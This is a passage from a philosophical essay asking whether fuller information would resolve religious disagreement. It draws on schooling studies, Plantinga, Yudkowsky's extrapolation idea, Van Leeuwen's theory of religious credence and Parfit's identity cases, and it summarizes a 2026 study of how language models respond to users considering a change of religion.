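To find out whether education changes religious belief, we need to compare people whose schooling differs for reasons unrelated to religion. Simple comparisons give contradictory answers. In the General Social Survey, Americans with more schooling attend religious services more often, yet attendance fell over the decades when schooling rose. Someone who enjoys group activities might stay in school longer and attend church more, without either causing the other.

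Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, got round this by using Canadian laws on compulsory schooling. Provinces changed these laws at different times, so some children had to stay at school longer than others because of where and when they were born. A conference version of the paper (Hungerman, 2013) describes the method. Hungerman took 755,386 people from the censuses of 1971, 1981, 1991 and 2001 and grouped them by sex, province of birth, year of birth and census. He then estimated how the extra schooling the laws produced affected the share of each group who reported no religion. To avoid mistaking a general decline in religion for an effect of the laws, he allowed for differences between generations and for separate trends in each province.

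Each additional year of education made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. Canadians without a religion rose from 4% of the population in 1971 to 16% in 2001, while average schooling rose by 1.9 years. If the estimate held for everyone, schooling would account for 7.6 points of the 12-point rise. It may well not, because the estimate comes from compulsory schooling laws, which affected only people who would otherwise have left school early. An extra year might have much less effect on someone who was going to university anyway.

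Mocan and Pogorelova (2014), in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, found similar results in Europe. People whom the law had kept at school longer described themselves as less religious, attended fewer services and prayed less. They were also less likely to believe in lucky charms or take account of horoscopes. According to The Economist (2014), each extra year of schooling reduced superstitious practices by 11 percentage points, although two-fifths of respondents still said they consulted horoscopes. The results on prayer are useful because Hungerman's census data record only affiliation.

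Hungerman also discusses two studies with different results. A 2002 study by Sander found no relationship between education and religion, and a 2007 study by Brown and Taylor found a positive one. Both used differences in parents' education to try to isolate the effect of a person's own education. Hungerman objects that parents may pass on to their children whatever makes a family both educated and religious, so parents' education is not a good substitute for an experiment. His objection seems right to me, so I would give the compulsory schooling studies more weight.

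They still do not show that information about God makes people less religious. A pupil who has to stay at school until 16 instead of 15 probably spends little of the extra year on arguments about God. She may learn some science that makes her doubt a sacred text, but the year also changes her life in other ways. Earlier research on the same Canadian laws found large effects on earnings and occupations, and a different job brings different colleagues. One philosopher in De Cruz's 2014 survey had become more sceptical about religion "not for any good reason", but mainly because of his or her peers. Many Canadians may also have become less religious because of the people around them.

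It is also unclear whether the extra schooling made people agree more. In 1971, 96% of Canadians had a religion, so as more of them gave it up, the country became more divided over whether to have one. If everyone eventually gave up religion, this division would disappear, but we can't tell from the effect of one more year at school whether that would happen.

### Conversations with an AI

An experiment could come closer to full information by having people discuss the arguments for and against God with an AI that can explain all of them and answer each person's objections. No published experiment of this kind seems to have measured people's belief in God before and after the conversation.

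Even a large change of mind in such an experiment would be hard to interpret. Suppose the believer talks to an AI for an hour and leaves much less confident that God exists. She may have learned about new evidence. But the AI may also have chosen one-sided examples or made claims faster than she could check them. She may also have trusted it because it seemed knowledgeable, and Brandt's test of desires rules out this last kind of influence.

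To tell persuasion from information, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI that argues for God or one that argues against. If each AI moved people a long way towards its own side, their beliefs would depend on which AI they got, and we could not say that either group now believed what the full evidence supports. Another group could hear both cases, with half hearing each case first. If the order made a lasting difference, the result would also fail Railton's condition about the order of learning.

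If believers and unbelievers ended up closer together after hearing both cases, whichever case they heard first, that would be better evidence that full information dissolves religious disagreement than any of the studies above. But if they had all talked to the same AI, they might agree because it had taught them to weigh the evidence the same way. The experimenters would need to repeat the test with AIs that weigh religious experience or scripture differently and see whether people still reached the same conclusion.

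## Can good reasoning be defined without deciding whether a religion is true?

A full-information idealization improves people's reasoning as well as their knowledge. Better reasoning is uncontroversial in Fred's case, because he only has to accept what he sees in the boxes. But many religions teach that people understand the most important things badly until God, or long practice, has changed them, while many secular writers regard religious belief as a product of bad reasoning. Anyone who programs an AI to correct people's errors therefore has to decide whose view of what counts as an error to use.

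### Plantinga's argument

Many unbelievers want to call belief in God irrational without having to prove that God does not exist. The philosopher Bertrand Russell joked that if he met God after death, he would still insist that he had been right not to believe: "Not enough evidence, God! Not enough evidence!"

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that this position is unstable. He calls the objection that belief in God is false a *de facto* objection, and the objection that it is irrational or unjustified, whether or not it is true, a *de jure* objection. Chan and Standefer (2025), in *Should atheists be worried about modal Calvinist epistemology?*, list Karl Marx's view of religion as the opium of the people and Sigmund Freud's view of it as wish fulfilment among Plantinga's examples of *de jure* objections.

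His argument uses the idea of warrant, which is whatever makes the difference between knowledge and a belief that merely happens to be true. A lucky guess may be true but has no warrant. For Plantinga, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the sort of environment that suits them, and that reliably produce true beliefs there. Eyesight and memory usually qualify. The argument then runs:

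1. If God exists, God created us, loves us and wants us to know him.
2. Such a God would probably give us a faculty that produces belief in God when it works properly.
3. So if God exists, belief in God probably has warrant, even for someone who can give no argument for it.
4. If God does not exist, there is probably no such faculty, and belief in God probably has no warrant.
5. So nobody can show that belief in God lacks warrant without showing that God does not exist.

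Plantinga follows the Protestant reformer John Calvin in calling the faculty the *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of divinity. A woman who looks at the night sky and finds herself believing that someone made it has not inferred this, just as she does not infer that a tree is in front of her when she sees one. Her belief could still lose its warrant if she learned of a strong enough reason against it, but Plantinga thinks philosophers have offered no reason that is strong enough.

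The argument also does not depend on his theory of warrant. Barnett (2017), in *A Probabilistic Defense of Proper De Jure Objections to Theism*, points out that an all-powerful God who wanted people to know him could presumably make their belief reasonable by any standard a critic chose.

If Plantinga is right that "it is really the unbeliever who displays epistemic malfunction", an AI might turn the unbeliever into a believer without teaching him any new facts, just by getting his faculties to work properly. But if there is no God, there is nothing to repair, and an AI that gave him a sense of divinity would be giving him a delusion. So the AI would have to know whether God exists to supply the right way of thinking, just as it had to know this on the truth reading to supply the right facts.

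### Can an agnostic say that belief is irrational?

Barnett objects that Plantinga's conclusion does not follow from premises about what is probable. His counterexample can be put in terms of 18 equally likely possibilities. God exists in nine of them, and belief in God is reasonable in seven of those nine. Belief is also reasonable in one of the nine in which God does not exist. So if God exists, belief is probably reasonable, as Plantinga says. But belief is reasonable in only eight of the 18 possibilities, so it is probably unreasonable, even though God is as likely to exist as not. An agnostic can therefore accept Plantinga's link between truth and rationality and still think that belief in God is probably unreasonable.

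But this agnostic can't be very confident that belief is unreasonable. The probability that belief is reasonable must be at least the probability that God exists multiplied by the probability that belief is reasonable if God exists. Suppose he grants that belief would have a 90% chance of being reasonable if God existed, but is 90% sure that it is unreasonable. Then he can give God's existence a probability of at most 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11, which is much closer to atheism than to agnosticism.

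Barnett accepts that objections based on the link between God's existence and the reasonableness of belief support only a weak conclusion. He suggests looking directly at how people come to believe, since many may do so through wishful thinking or a stubborn commitment to tradition. But even strong evidence of this kind has the same limit, because a critic who is almost certain that belief is unreasonable must either think that God probably doesn't exist or deny that belief would probably be reasonable if God did.

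Chan and Standefer deny it. They use the name "modal Calvinism" for the view that if God exists, belief in God is rationally compelling all over the world and there are no reasonable unbelievers. On this view, *de jure* objections fail even if there is no God. Atheists can accept the conditional claim, and some rely on it. J. L. Schellenberg, for example, argues that a loving God would not leave anyone in reasonable unbelief, and that there is no such God because some unbelievers are reasonable.

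An atheist who argues this way seems to concede that, if God exists, he himself must be irrational and perhaps self-deceived. Curtis replied in 2021 that the atheist can keep the arguments of Marx or Freud and stop claiming that they would hold even if God existed. Chan and Standefer find this plausible but think the atheist need not give up so much.

Suppose the conditional claim is only that God would *probably* make belief compelling, which allows that God might have a reason to stay hidden, such as preserving people's freedom to decide how to live. Chan and Standefer argue that we should then ask how likely belief is to be reasonable if God made this world, rather than how often it would be reasonable across all the worlds God might have made. This world contains many thoughtful and decent unbelievers, devout people who struggle to find grounds for their faith and eventually lose it,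 and people who never hear of a single creator. If God exists, we already know that our world is unusual, and it would be only a little more unusual if most belief in God were unreasonable too. The unbeliever can therefore replace his 90% with a much lower figure, and Russell could have been reasoning well even if he later met God.

If God would instead *necessarily* leave no reasonable unbelievers, then a single one would prove that there is no God, so the atheist has even less to worry about. Chan and Standefer offer a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement, to anyone who still wants to ask what would follow if God did exist in our world. They treat the Calvinist claim as both true and false, set it aside, and reason normally from everything else, including the evidence that belief is unreasonable.

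No defender of Plantinga seems to have published a reply. An obvious one is that Chan and Standefer assume well-informed people know that reasonable unbelievers exist, which Calvin denied. Chan and Standefer answer that many theists also accept that such people exist. They also argue against Calvin's explanation that unbelievers sinfully deceive themselves. They take self-deception to mean believing something and its opposite at the same time, and they think this state is too unstable to explain whole nations with no idea of God. They add that psychologists should be able to detect such self-deception, and there is no evidence that they have.

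I find this a convincing argument against the claim that every unbeliever is deceiving himself. But a faculty can also be weak or damaged without any self-deception, and I find it hard to see how anyone could test for that. An optician can test eyesight because she knows what is on the chart. To test someone's sense of God in the same way, we would already have to know whether God exists.

### Explaining belief without God

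A naturalist, who thinks that nature is all there is, can argue instead that believers' faculties are misleading them. On one common account, our ancestors evolved to detect other minds too readily, because a false alarm about a predator does little harm, while missing a real one can be fatal. This habit might also lead people to see intentions behind storms and illnesses. Freud explained belief in God by our wish for protection. A secular builder who accepted such explanations would treat belief in God as a bias and expect an idealized believer to lose it.

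But a belief can have a natural explanation and still be true, or even amount to knowledge, as with our belief that there are trees, which we can see because of evolution. The explanation discredits belief in God only if people would have believed whether or not God existed. Khramov (2025), in *Naturalism is an unexpected ally of theism in tackling the problem*, argues that the scientific evidence cannot establish this. He reduces naturalism to two claims he thinks science supports, that nothing outside the physical world affects what happens in it and that a person's mind cannot change without a change in the brain. Both could be true even if God set up the universe at the beginning so that certain people would later believe.

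Khramov's example is a speculative theory that a falling meteor caused St Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus. Even if it did, God could have chosen the laws of nature and the starting conditions so that the meteor fell at the right time and place. This requires the world to be predictable enough at the scale of meteors and brains, and Khramov thinks that quantum randomness averages out at that scale. Someone who adds to naturalism the claim that there is no creator assumes that God does not exist, so it would be circular for them to use naturalism to discredit belief in God.

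Two more modest arguments avoid this circularity. If human beings would be about equally likely to believe in gods whether or not there were any, then widespread belief has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence for God. This matters much more to someone who believes mainly because the idea comes naturally to her and to everyone she knows than to someone with other reasons. Chan and Standefer note that evolutionary arguments typically leave open whether there are good independent arguments for God.

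The other argument starts from the variety of religious beliefs. The habit of seeing minds everywhere has presumably helped to produce belief in ancestral ghosts, forest spirits, quarrelling families of gods and a single creator. These beliefs cannot all be accurate, so the habit often misleads people, whichever religion is true. A Christian can accept this without giving up any of her beliefs, because if sin has damaged our sense of God, as Calvin taught, we should expect a great deal of error. But she then needs some reason to think that her own sense of God is undamaged.

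A builder might try to be fair by removing every belief that a person would have held whether or not it was true. This rule would affect unbelievers as well as believers, since many people are unbelievers because their parents or friends are, or perhaps, like some of the Canadians in Hungerman's study, because the law kept them at school longer. Applied strictly, the rule might leave most people with no opinion about God at all, which is a third position in the dispute rather than a neutral one.

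### Grace, fitra and insight

Religions have their own accounts of what a person needs to see things clearly, and more information is only a small part of it. In Plantinga's version of Christian teaching, sin has damaged the sense of divinity, and the Holy Spirit repairs it so that it reliably produces true beliefs again (summarized by the pseudonymous blogger exapologist, 2012, in *I. Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology and His Mature Account of Warranted Belief*). Christians usually call this help grace, meaning that God gives it freely. An AI couldn't supply grace, however much it knew. At most, it could try to predict what a person would believe after receiving it.

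Muslims believe that God creates every human being with a natural disposition, *fitra*, which on a common interpretation inclines us to acknowledge him. According to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, every child is born in this condition, and its parents then make it a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. An idealization based on *fitra* would mostly remove influences on a person's beliefs. If an AI could remove the distorting effects of upbringing, many Muslims would expect the person to believe in one God. A secular psychologist also notices that children tend to adopt their parents' religion, but expects a child without that influence to have no religion, or confused intuitions about spirits.

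Buddhists teach that the ignorance behind suffering is a deep habit of treating ourselves as lasting selves and clinging to things that do not last. Traditional Buddhist texts distinguish the understanding gained through meditation from the kinds gained by hearing a teaching or thinking it through. Someone could read everything ever written about impermanence and still lack the understanding that comes from meditation. If this is right, then to work out what a person would want if fully informed, an AI would have to predict how years of practice would change that person's desires as well as their beliefs, since the practice is supposed to weaken craving.

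These accounts cannot all be used at once, because they lead to conflicting beliefs. Repair by the Holy Spirit leads to Christian belief. A restored *fitra* leads to belief in a God who, in Islamic teaching, has no son. Buddhist insight does not lead to belief in a creator. Each tradition can explain, without contradicting itself, why followers of the others fail to see the truth.

Aijaz, a philosopher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, makes this objection to Plantinga. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on Christianity, and the French philosopher Denis Diderot later remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Aijaz argues that Muslims can likewise adopt Plantinga's account of warrant with a few small changes. He thinks this gives reflective Christians who rely on that account a reason to doubt that their belief is rational.

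Khramov compares the problem to a horse race in which the more equally qualified runners there are, the less confident someone can be in a favourite. His solution is to disqualify some religions. If nothing outside the physical world can interfere with it, only a creator who controlled how the universe began could have caused people to have true religious beliefs. Poseidon could not have, so anyone who believed in him would be right only by luck. Even if this argument works, it doesn't disqualify Judaism, Christianity or Islam, since all three teach that there is such a creator. It also doesn't settle the disagreement between Christians and Muslims about whether God became a man.

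### Would anyone who was informed and free reject God?

The Christian philosopher Thomas Talbott argues that God will eventually save everyone, and his argument resembles the case for dissolution. In Christian teaching, people can be truly happy only in union with God, so anyone who rejects God for ever chooses her own misery. Talbott argues that if she does this because she doesn't understand what she is choosing, her choice is not fully informed. If she understands but cannot resist some destructive desire, she is not free. Once God has removed her ignorance and freed her from the desire, she has no motive left for rejecting him.

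Jerry Walls, who defends the traditional doctrine that some people may be lost forever, replies that evil offers its own satisfactions. A person can prefer resentment or pride to happiness with God and hide from himself what he loses by choosing it. Walls thinks this power to deceive ourselves may be part of moral freedom. If so, God cannot remove every illusion and still leave the choice to us.

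Talbott's argument is hard to refute with an example, because he can say that anyone who rejects God must be either misinformed or unfree. This is a reason for caution, since a secular philosopher could just as easily claim that nobody who was fully informed and free from fear would worship God, and could explain away every devout scholar in the same way. Both claims depend largely on what counts as "free", not just on the effects of information.

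If Walls is right, extrapolation also faces a problem unrelated to evidence. Two copies of the same person, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, might freely make opposite choices about God, in which case there would be no single answer to what the person would want. Yudkowsky would count this as spread. An AI that got a single answer by removing the person's capacity for self-deception might, on Walls's view, have made the choice for him.

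### What two builders would put into the formula

The phrases "knew more" and "were more the people we wished we were" stop looking neutral when someone has to turn them into a program. To help a believer know more, a secular builder would presumably give her the findings of the sciences, the arguments for and against God, and the psychology of religion. A Christian builder might include all of that but object that she still did not know God in the way we know a person, not just facts about them. He might think her better informed after an hour of prayer than after a thousand books. The secular builder would think the prayer strengthened her belief without giving her any new evidence.

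The second phrase refers to the believer's own wishes, so the builders have less room to impose theirs. She may wish that she trusted God more and doubted less. Granting this wish would make her more devout, but giving her more knowledge might take away her faith. The result could therefore depend on which the AI did first, much as Railton's could depend on the order in which a person learns things. Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent result for humanity. Here, the AI would be choosing whichever order made people agree, and their agreement would not be a reason to think they had found the truth.

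At the end of his essay, Yudkowsky considers whether the AI should follow a wise minority instead of everyone. He asks how the AI could know what is wiser, "if not by looking at your judgment of wisdom". He points out that we cannot ask what definition of the nonsense word "flongy" someone would choose if she were flongier, because we would need the definition first. But we can ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, make her wiser by that definition, and then ask again. He thinks programmers who wrote in their own criteria for wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy.

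Starting from each person's own judgment is fairer than starting from either builder's. But the believer may hold, with the Book of Proverbs, that wisdom begins with the fear of the Lord, and the unbeliever that a wise person believes nothing without evidence. Each would use their current definition to choose the next one, round after round, and they could easily settle on different definitions. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That is reasonable for many differences, but a believer who thinks one of those outcomes is cut off from God will not regard it as good.

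Yudkowsky also reassures people who think one book contains all goodness. If the Pnakotic Manuscripts (a fictional text from H. P. Lovecraft's stories) really are the source of goodness and light, he says, "you're covered", presumably because people who knew more would recognize this. On Plantinga's account, though, people might need working faculties to recognize the true scripture, so a process that didn't repair faulty ones could miss it.

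In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many procedures for idealizing a person, that they may lead to very different values, and that the facts about the person as she is now may not single one out. She could ask her idealized selves which procedure to use, but she would first have to decide which of them to ask. Carlsmith still thinks that such selves can be useful advisers, though she would have to decide for herself which of them to trust.

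A believer's choice of which version of herself to trust is a religious one. Trusting the version that has prayed for fifty years already favors belief, and trusting the version that has studied the psychology of religion for fifty years probably favors unbelief.

### How AI models advise people who want to change religion

Builders might hope to avoid this problem by leaving the details to a capable AI. Present models, at least, come from companies with no declared religious aim, and we can check how evenly these models treat different faiths. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty et al., May 2026) tested 20 language models from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life but now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts.

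The researchers used 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, and asked each model about every change from one to another. This gave 182 questions per model and 3,640 responses in total. GPT 5.4 scored each response from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people also rated a sample of 28 responses, and its scores were within one point of theirs 88% of the time.

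Every model treated some religions differently from others. All 20 were more favourable to joining the Catholic Church than to leaving it, and all 20 were more favourable to leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than to joining them. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses and 17% lower for atheism. The odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% and 103% higher. (Atheism did not meet with general hostility, since the models tended to support people who wanted to move in either direction.)

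The models also differed from one another. Grok 4.20 had the strongest preferences and, unlike several other models, favoured atheism and agnosticism. Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.4 disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. The religions involved accounted for 30.2% of the variation in scores, the model for 14.8%, and how particular models treated particular religions for another 21.1%. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between models comes from the training companies give them after their initial training on large amounts of text.

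A model can respond unevenly to different religions without being unfair. Some religions do not seek converts, and some shun members who leave, so a sensible adviser might well urge more caution about joining them. For this reason, Israelsen and colleagues do not call the differences bias. They tested only single questions, with no conversation history, and they told the AI judge that it was looking for bias, which may have affected its scores. Most of the team work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints, one of the 14 groups in the study. A foundation that employs one team member helped pay for the study. The scores measure encouragement, so they don't show which religion a model would judge to be true or which religion is true.

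Some of the responses show a model adopting one side's idea of how to reason. When a lifelong Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick suggested exploring the doubts through prayer, scripture and conversations with spiritual leaders. A priest might give the same advice, and if God exists it may be very good advice. But an agnostic would say that praying about whether to believe in God already partly assumes that God exists.

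## Do religion, personal identity and consciousness pose questions that information can answer?

So far, the believer and the unbeliever have disagreed about a question of fact, which is whether there is a God to whom her life belongs. Full information can dissolve such disagreements only if the questions have answers. Some philosophers deny that religious questions do, because they think religious statements don't describe the world. Others think that many people who make these statements don't believe them in the ordinary sense. Personal identity raises a different problem, since someone who knew every fact about a case might still have to choose what to care about. Philosophers also disagree about whether physical information could ever be enough to answer questions about consciousness.

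### The Last Judgement and the German aeroplane

In the summer of 1938, Ludwig Wittgenstein gave three lectures on religious belief in Cambridge, which survive in notes by someone who attended. Hilary Putnam discusses them in his Gifford lecture *Wittgenstein on Religious Belief*. Wittgenstein imagines a man who says that the particles of Wittgenstein's dead body will rejoin in a thousand years and that Wittgenstein will be resurrected. If asked, Wittgenstein would say that he doesn't believe this, but also that he isn't contradicting the man.

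Wittgenstein compares two conversations. If one person says there is a German aeroplane overhead and another replies that he isn't so sure, they are fairly close to agreeing. If one person says he believes in a Last Judgement and the other replies "Possibly", there is "an enormous gulf" between them. The believer's belief shows in how it governs his whole life, including the pleasures he gives up and the risks he takes, and is not an estimate of probability. He may even admit that many other things are better established. Putnam contrasts this with building a bridge, where someone who began to doubt the design would stop work and run more tests. A religious person may doubt and still live by the belief.

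On this view, more evidence would not lead our two people to agree, because they were never weighing the same hypothesis. When the believer says that her life belongs to God, she might be expressing a way of seeing each day as something given to her. The unbeliever does not see his days that way, but he has not found evidence against doing so.

The philosopher D. Z. Phillips developed Wittgenstein's approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Language* (2017), his early work treats religious belief as the expression of a moral vision and denies that praise of God refers to some object. By the 1990s he accepted that "God" refers to something and that God's reality is a matter of fact, but he thought we still had to work out what reference and fact mean in religion. Putnam similarly held that each area of language has its own standards of justification, so the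 authority of the Bible or the Pope might support a religious claim but not a scientific one. An AI that followed this approach could correct a Catholic who had misunderstood Catholic teaching, but it would have no shared standard for telling her that she was wrong to be a Catholic.

People who have lost their faith are a problem for Wittgenstein's claim that unbelievers cannot contradict believers. In *Religious Belief and Contradiction*, Radford (1975) observes that this claim seems to go against our experience, "particularly if we are apostates", and to protect believers from the most direct criticism. Someone who leaves a church often thinks she has found out that something she used to believe is false.

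*Disagreement and Picture in Wittgenstein's 'Lectures on Religious Belief'* makes a similar point with two people, Jones and Smith. If they give different answers to a sum, but Smith is using the plus sign for something other than addition, they don't really disagree. But if Jones believes there will be a Last Judgement and Smith believes there won't, most of us would say that they do disagree and that one of them is wrong. To deny this, we would need some reason to think that they mean different things by the same words. It doesn't seem to be enough that Jones has organized his life around the belief, since people also organize their lives around plain facts, such as having a serious illness.

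### Religion as a plan or a story

R. B. Braithwaite went further in a 1955 lecture, arguing that religious statements are "primarily declarations of adherence to a policy of action". Someone who says that God is love is announcing that she intends to live a life of selfless love. The stories about Jesus help her do this even if she only keeps them in mind and doesn't believe them. *Propositional Element in Religious Belief* quotes Braithwaite's remark that in a conversion "there may be no specifically intellectual change at all", because the change is in the will.

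If Braithwaite is right, full information would correct very little. A believer who opposed assisted dying would be committed to a policy of not ending lives, which she could keep after learning that her religion's stories were untrue. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Braithwaite ties the whole of Christian doctrine to a single policy, so "God is love" and "Christ rose from the dead" would mean the same thing.

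George Berkeley had applied a similar idea much more selectively in his dialogue *Alciphron* (1732). He thought that we have no clear idea of grace or the Trinity, and that talk of them is useful because it makes people live better. But he treated God's existence as a fact and thought that many Christian claims were rationally defensible. This mixed view probably describes many believers better than Braithwaite's account does, although people don't agree on how to decide which doctrines belong in which group. It also doesn't change the question about assisted dying, because the believer's argument depends on whether God exists, not on how grace works.

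Religious fictionalists accept that religious statements make claims about the world, but say that people can use them without believing them. Some recommend this to people who think religion is false. Robin Le Poidevin describes a religious service as a game of make-believe in which people pretend to pray to God and are genuinely moved. The Sea of Faith Network, inspired by the theologian Don Cupitt, promotes Christian practice without belief.

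Deng (2015), in *Religion for naturalists*, defends a modest form of religious make-believe. She compares it to a Sherlock Holmes fan spending a day in London following Holmes's routes, knowing that he never existed. Deng accepts that people who make believe lose much of the comfort of religion, because however much a story moves them, it still matters whether they will actually see their loved ones again after death.

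Deng also argues that make-believe can't supply reasons for a decision. If someone only pretends that God forbids her to remarry, God's prohibition cannot be her reason for staying single. She has to rely on her own moral view of remarriage, though the story may help her discover what that view is. A fictionalist who opposed assisted dying would likewise need a reason that did not depend on God. She and the unbeliever already agree that there is no God, so correcting beliefs about God cannot resolve any disagreement they have about assisted dying.

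Few people who had chosen to be fictionalists would mind being called fictionalists, but it is much more controversial to say this of ordinary believers. Georges Rey, for example, thinks that anyone with a basic scientific education can see that religious claims are false, and that believers with such an education are deceiving themselves. This assumes that religion is false, which is what our two people disagree about. Neil Van Leeuwen has tried to show, without that assumption, that many believers don't believe their religion in the ordinary way.

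### Factual belief and religious credence

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two different states of mind, much as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals. We say that someone believes there are almonds in the cupboard and that she believes Christ is alive, but on his view these are different kinds of state, not the same state with different contents.

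In his terms, a factual belief guides what a person does in every setting where it is relevant, provides the background for her other thinking, and tends to disappear when she meets evidence against it. In one experiment he describes, adults and children pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie. When an adult took a real bite, the children were surprised and even upset, because they still believed during the game that it was Playdough.

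Van Leeuwen thinks religious attitudes, which he calls credences, often lack all three properties. People take a credence as a guide to how they ought to live, and it becomes part of who they are. They freely add details to it, and they may give it up when they lose respect for the person who taught it. In a study he cites of people leaving cults, a conflict of values, such as discovering that a guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

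He gives more evidence in a later paper, *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. The Vezo people of Madagascar are more likely to say that a dead ancestor can see or think if someone asks them in a ritual setting. In Morocco, every Muslim shopkeeper who chose between charitable donations while the call to prayer was audible picked the most generous option, but fewer than half did so in the 20 minutes afterwards. In predominantly Christian American states, people look at less pornography than other Americans do on Sundays but more during the rest of the week. If they believed as a matter of fact that God was always watching, we would expect some restraint on Tuesdays too. (The American figures compare states, so the people who abstain on Sunday may not be the ones who make up for it later.)

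The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that any of this requires a special attitude. Some ideas are harder to think with than others, and we may fail to use them even when we believe them. Levy (2017) gives the example of people who have studied evolution at college and still reason about nature in ways that contradict it. Evolution is difficult to picture, so they fail to use it even though they have not rejected it. Levy's paper *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* collects other cases in which non-religious beliefs vary with the setting, and cases in which supernatural beliefs do not.

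Van Leeuwen replies that Levy's explanation works for the physicist who doesn't use her equations to catch a ball, but "God is watching" is not a difficult thought. Research on religion suggests that popular ideas about gods spread because they come easily to people. This is a good reply, but it does not show that the shopkeepers lack a factual belief. A driver who passes an accident may slow down for a few miles and then speed up again, even though he believed the whole time that speeding is dangerous.

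By 2024, Levy was claiming in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* that the content explains many of these cases, "but far from all". Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, also thinks that religious beliefs differ from factual ones in what they are about, not in the attitude people take to them.

### Uncertainty, grief and the age of the Earth

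Another explanation is that many people believe their religion but are not sure of it. *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), Van Leeuwen's book-length version of his theory, describes a charismatic Christian who attributed a shock from a coffee maker to a demon but also repaired the coffee maker. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this makes perfect sense for someone who is 75% confident that it was a demon. Likewise, someone can pray for a sick child and call a doctor without any make-believe. In Bayesian terms, these believers assign their religious beliefs an ordinary probability that evidence could raise or lower.

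The same goes for grief. Rey imagines one husband whose wife must spend two years in a luxurious convalescent hospital before he can join her, and another whose wife is about to die and who expects to follow her in two years. Rey asks why the second husband, if he really believed in heaven, wouldn't be at least as glad as the first. Hill's *Why People Who Believe in God Fear Death* offers several answers. Fear does not always follow belief, as when visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon cling to the edge even though they know it is safe. Someone with a 90% chance of paradise, a 5% chance of hell and a 5% chance of ceasing to exist would have good reason to be nervous. And a young widower may face fifty years of separation, not two. Hill writes that when his own father died, believing they would meet again made no difference to his sadness.

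The review's strongest objection concerns conflicts with science. A person can rationally believe that the Earth is billions of years old while imagining that it is young. If religious credence were as separate from factual belief as imagination is, believers could accept both the geologists' figure and the literal story of creation without feeling any tension. The reviewer expects that most would feel tension. Some reject the geology, and others decide that the story is a metaphor. The reviewer suggests testing this prediction, but it fits the American data on evolution, in which fundamentalists were less likely than other religious people to accept that humans evolved.

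### Which believers are these?

Each account fits some people. Braithwaite and the fictionalists describe members of the Sea of Faith Network quite well. Van Leeuwen's account fits someone who says at a Passover meal that God spared the Israelites' firstborn, and later insists that it never happened. It does not fit a creationist who rejects mainstream geology because it contradicts Genesis. *I'm a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* (Coyne, 2015) summarizes Van Leeuwen as placing religious people on a spectrum from "fakers", who believe none of what they profess, to "fanatics", who take all of it as fact.

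Nobody knows how many people are at each point on that spectrum. According to the review, Van Leeuwen's book has no systematic evidence on how people are distributed. Levy adds that the playful charismatic Christians on whom Van Leeuwen partly relies are whiter, richer and better educated than most of the world's believers. Until someone measures the distribution, it is probably safest to assume that a large share of religious people think their main doctrines are true and would be mistaken if those doctrines were false.

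The believer opposes assisted dying because she thinks there is a God to whom life belongs. If she held this as a credence, meaning an attitude that doesn't respond to evidence, an AI that only gave her evidence would leave it unchanged. An AI that removed every such attitude would take away part of her identity. The same could be true of the unbeliever, who might cling to the idea that his life is entirely his own because it marks him as a member of the secular side. Van Leeuwen (2026), in a piece on *Religion as Make-Believe*, argues that people can hold political ideas in this way too, and repeats the book's line that "Anything can be sacralized."

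### Parfit's scanner

Personal identity is different because we can imagine cases in which nobody lacks evidence. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and thinks he is Parfit. Has Parfit travelled to Mars, or has he died and left a copy?

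In a second version, the scanner leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. He can talk to the replica on Mars. He now finds it much harder to think he will survive, even though the replica is exactly like the one in the first version.

Parfit's other main case is division. Suppose surgeons could transplant half of someone's brain into a new body, and either half would be enough to preserve his memories and character. If they transplanted one half and destroyed the other, most of us would say that he survived. But suppose they transplant each half into a different body. He cannot be both of the resulting people, since they are two people and he is one. Nothing makes him one rather than the other. And it would be odd to say that he has died, when either transplant alone would have saved him.

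Parfit concludes that a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. So if one person divided into two, no further fact, such as the location of a soul, would make one of the survivors the original. Once we knew how their brains and memories were related to his, we would know everything there is to know. Parfit compares this to a club that closes and reopens years later with the same name and rules. We could know its whole history and still ask whether it was the same club, but we would only be asking what to call it.

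He thinks that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, and that someone who divides into two people is continuous with both. A critic could know the same facts and care more about keeping the same body. More information won't settle their disagreement, because it is about what to care about, though argument might still change one of their minds.

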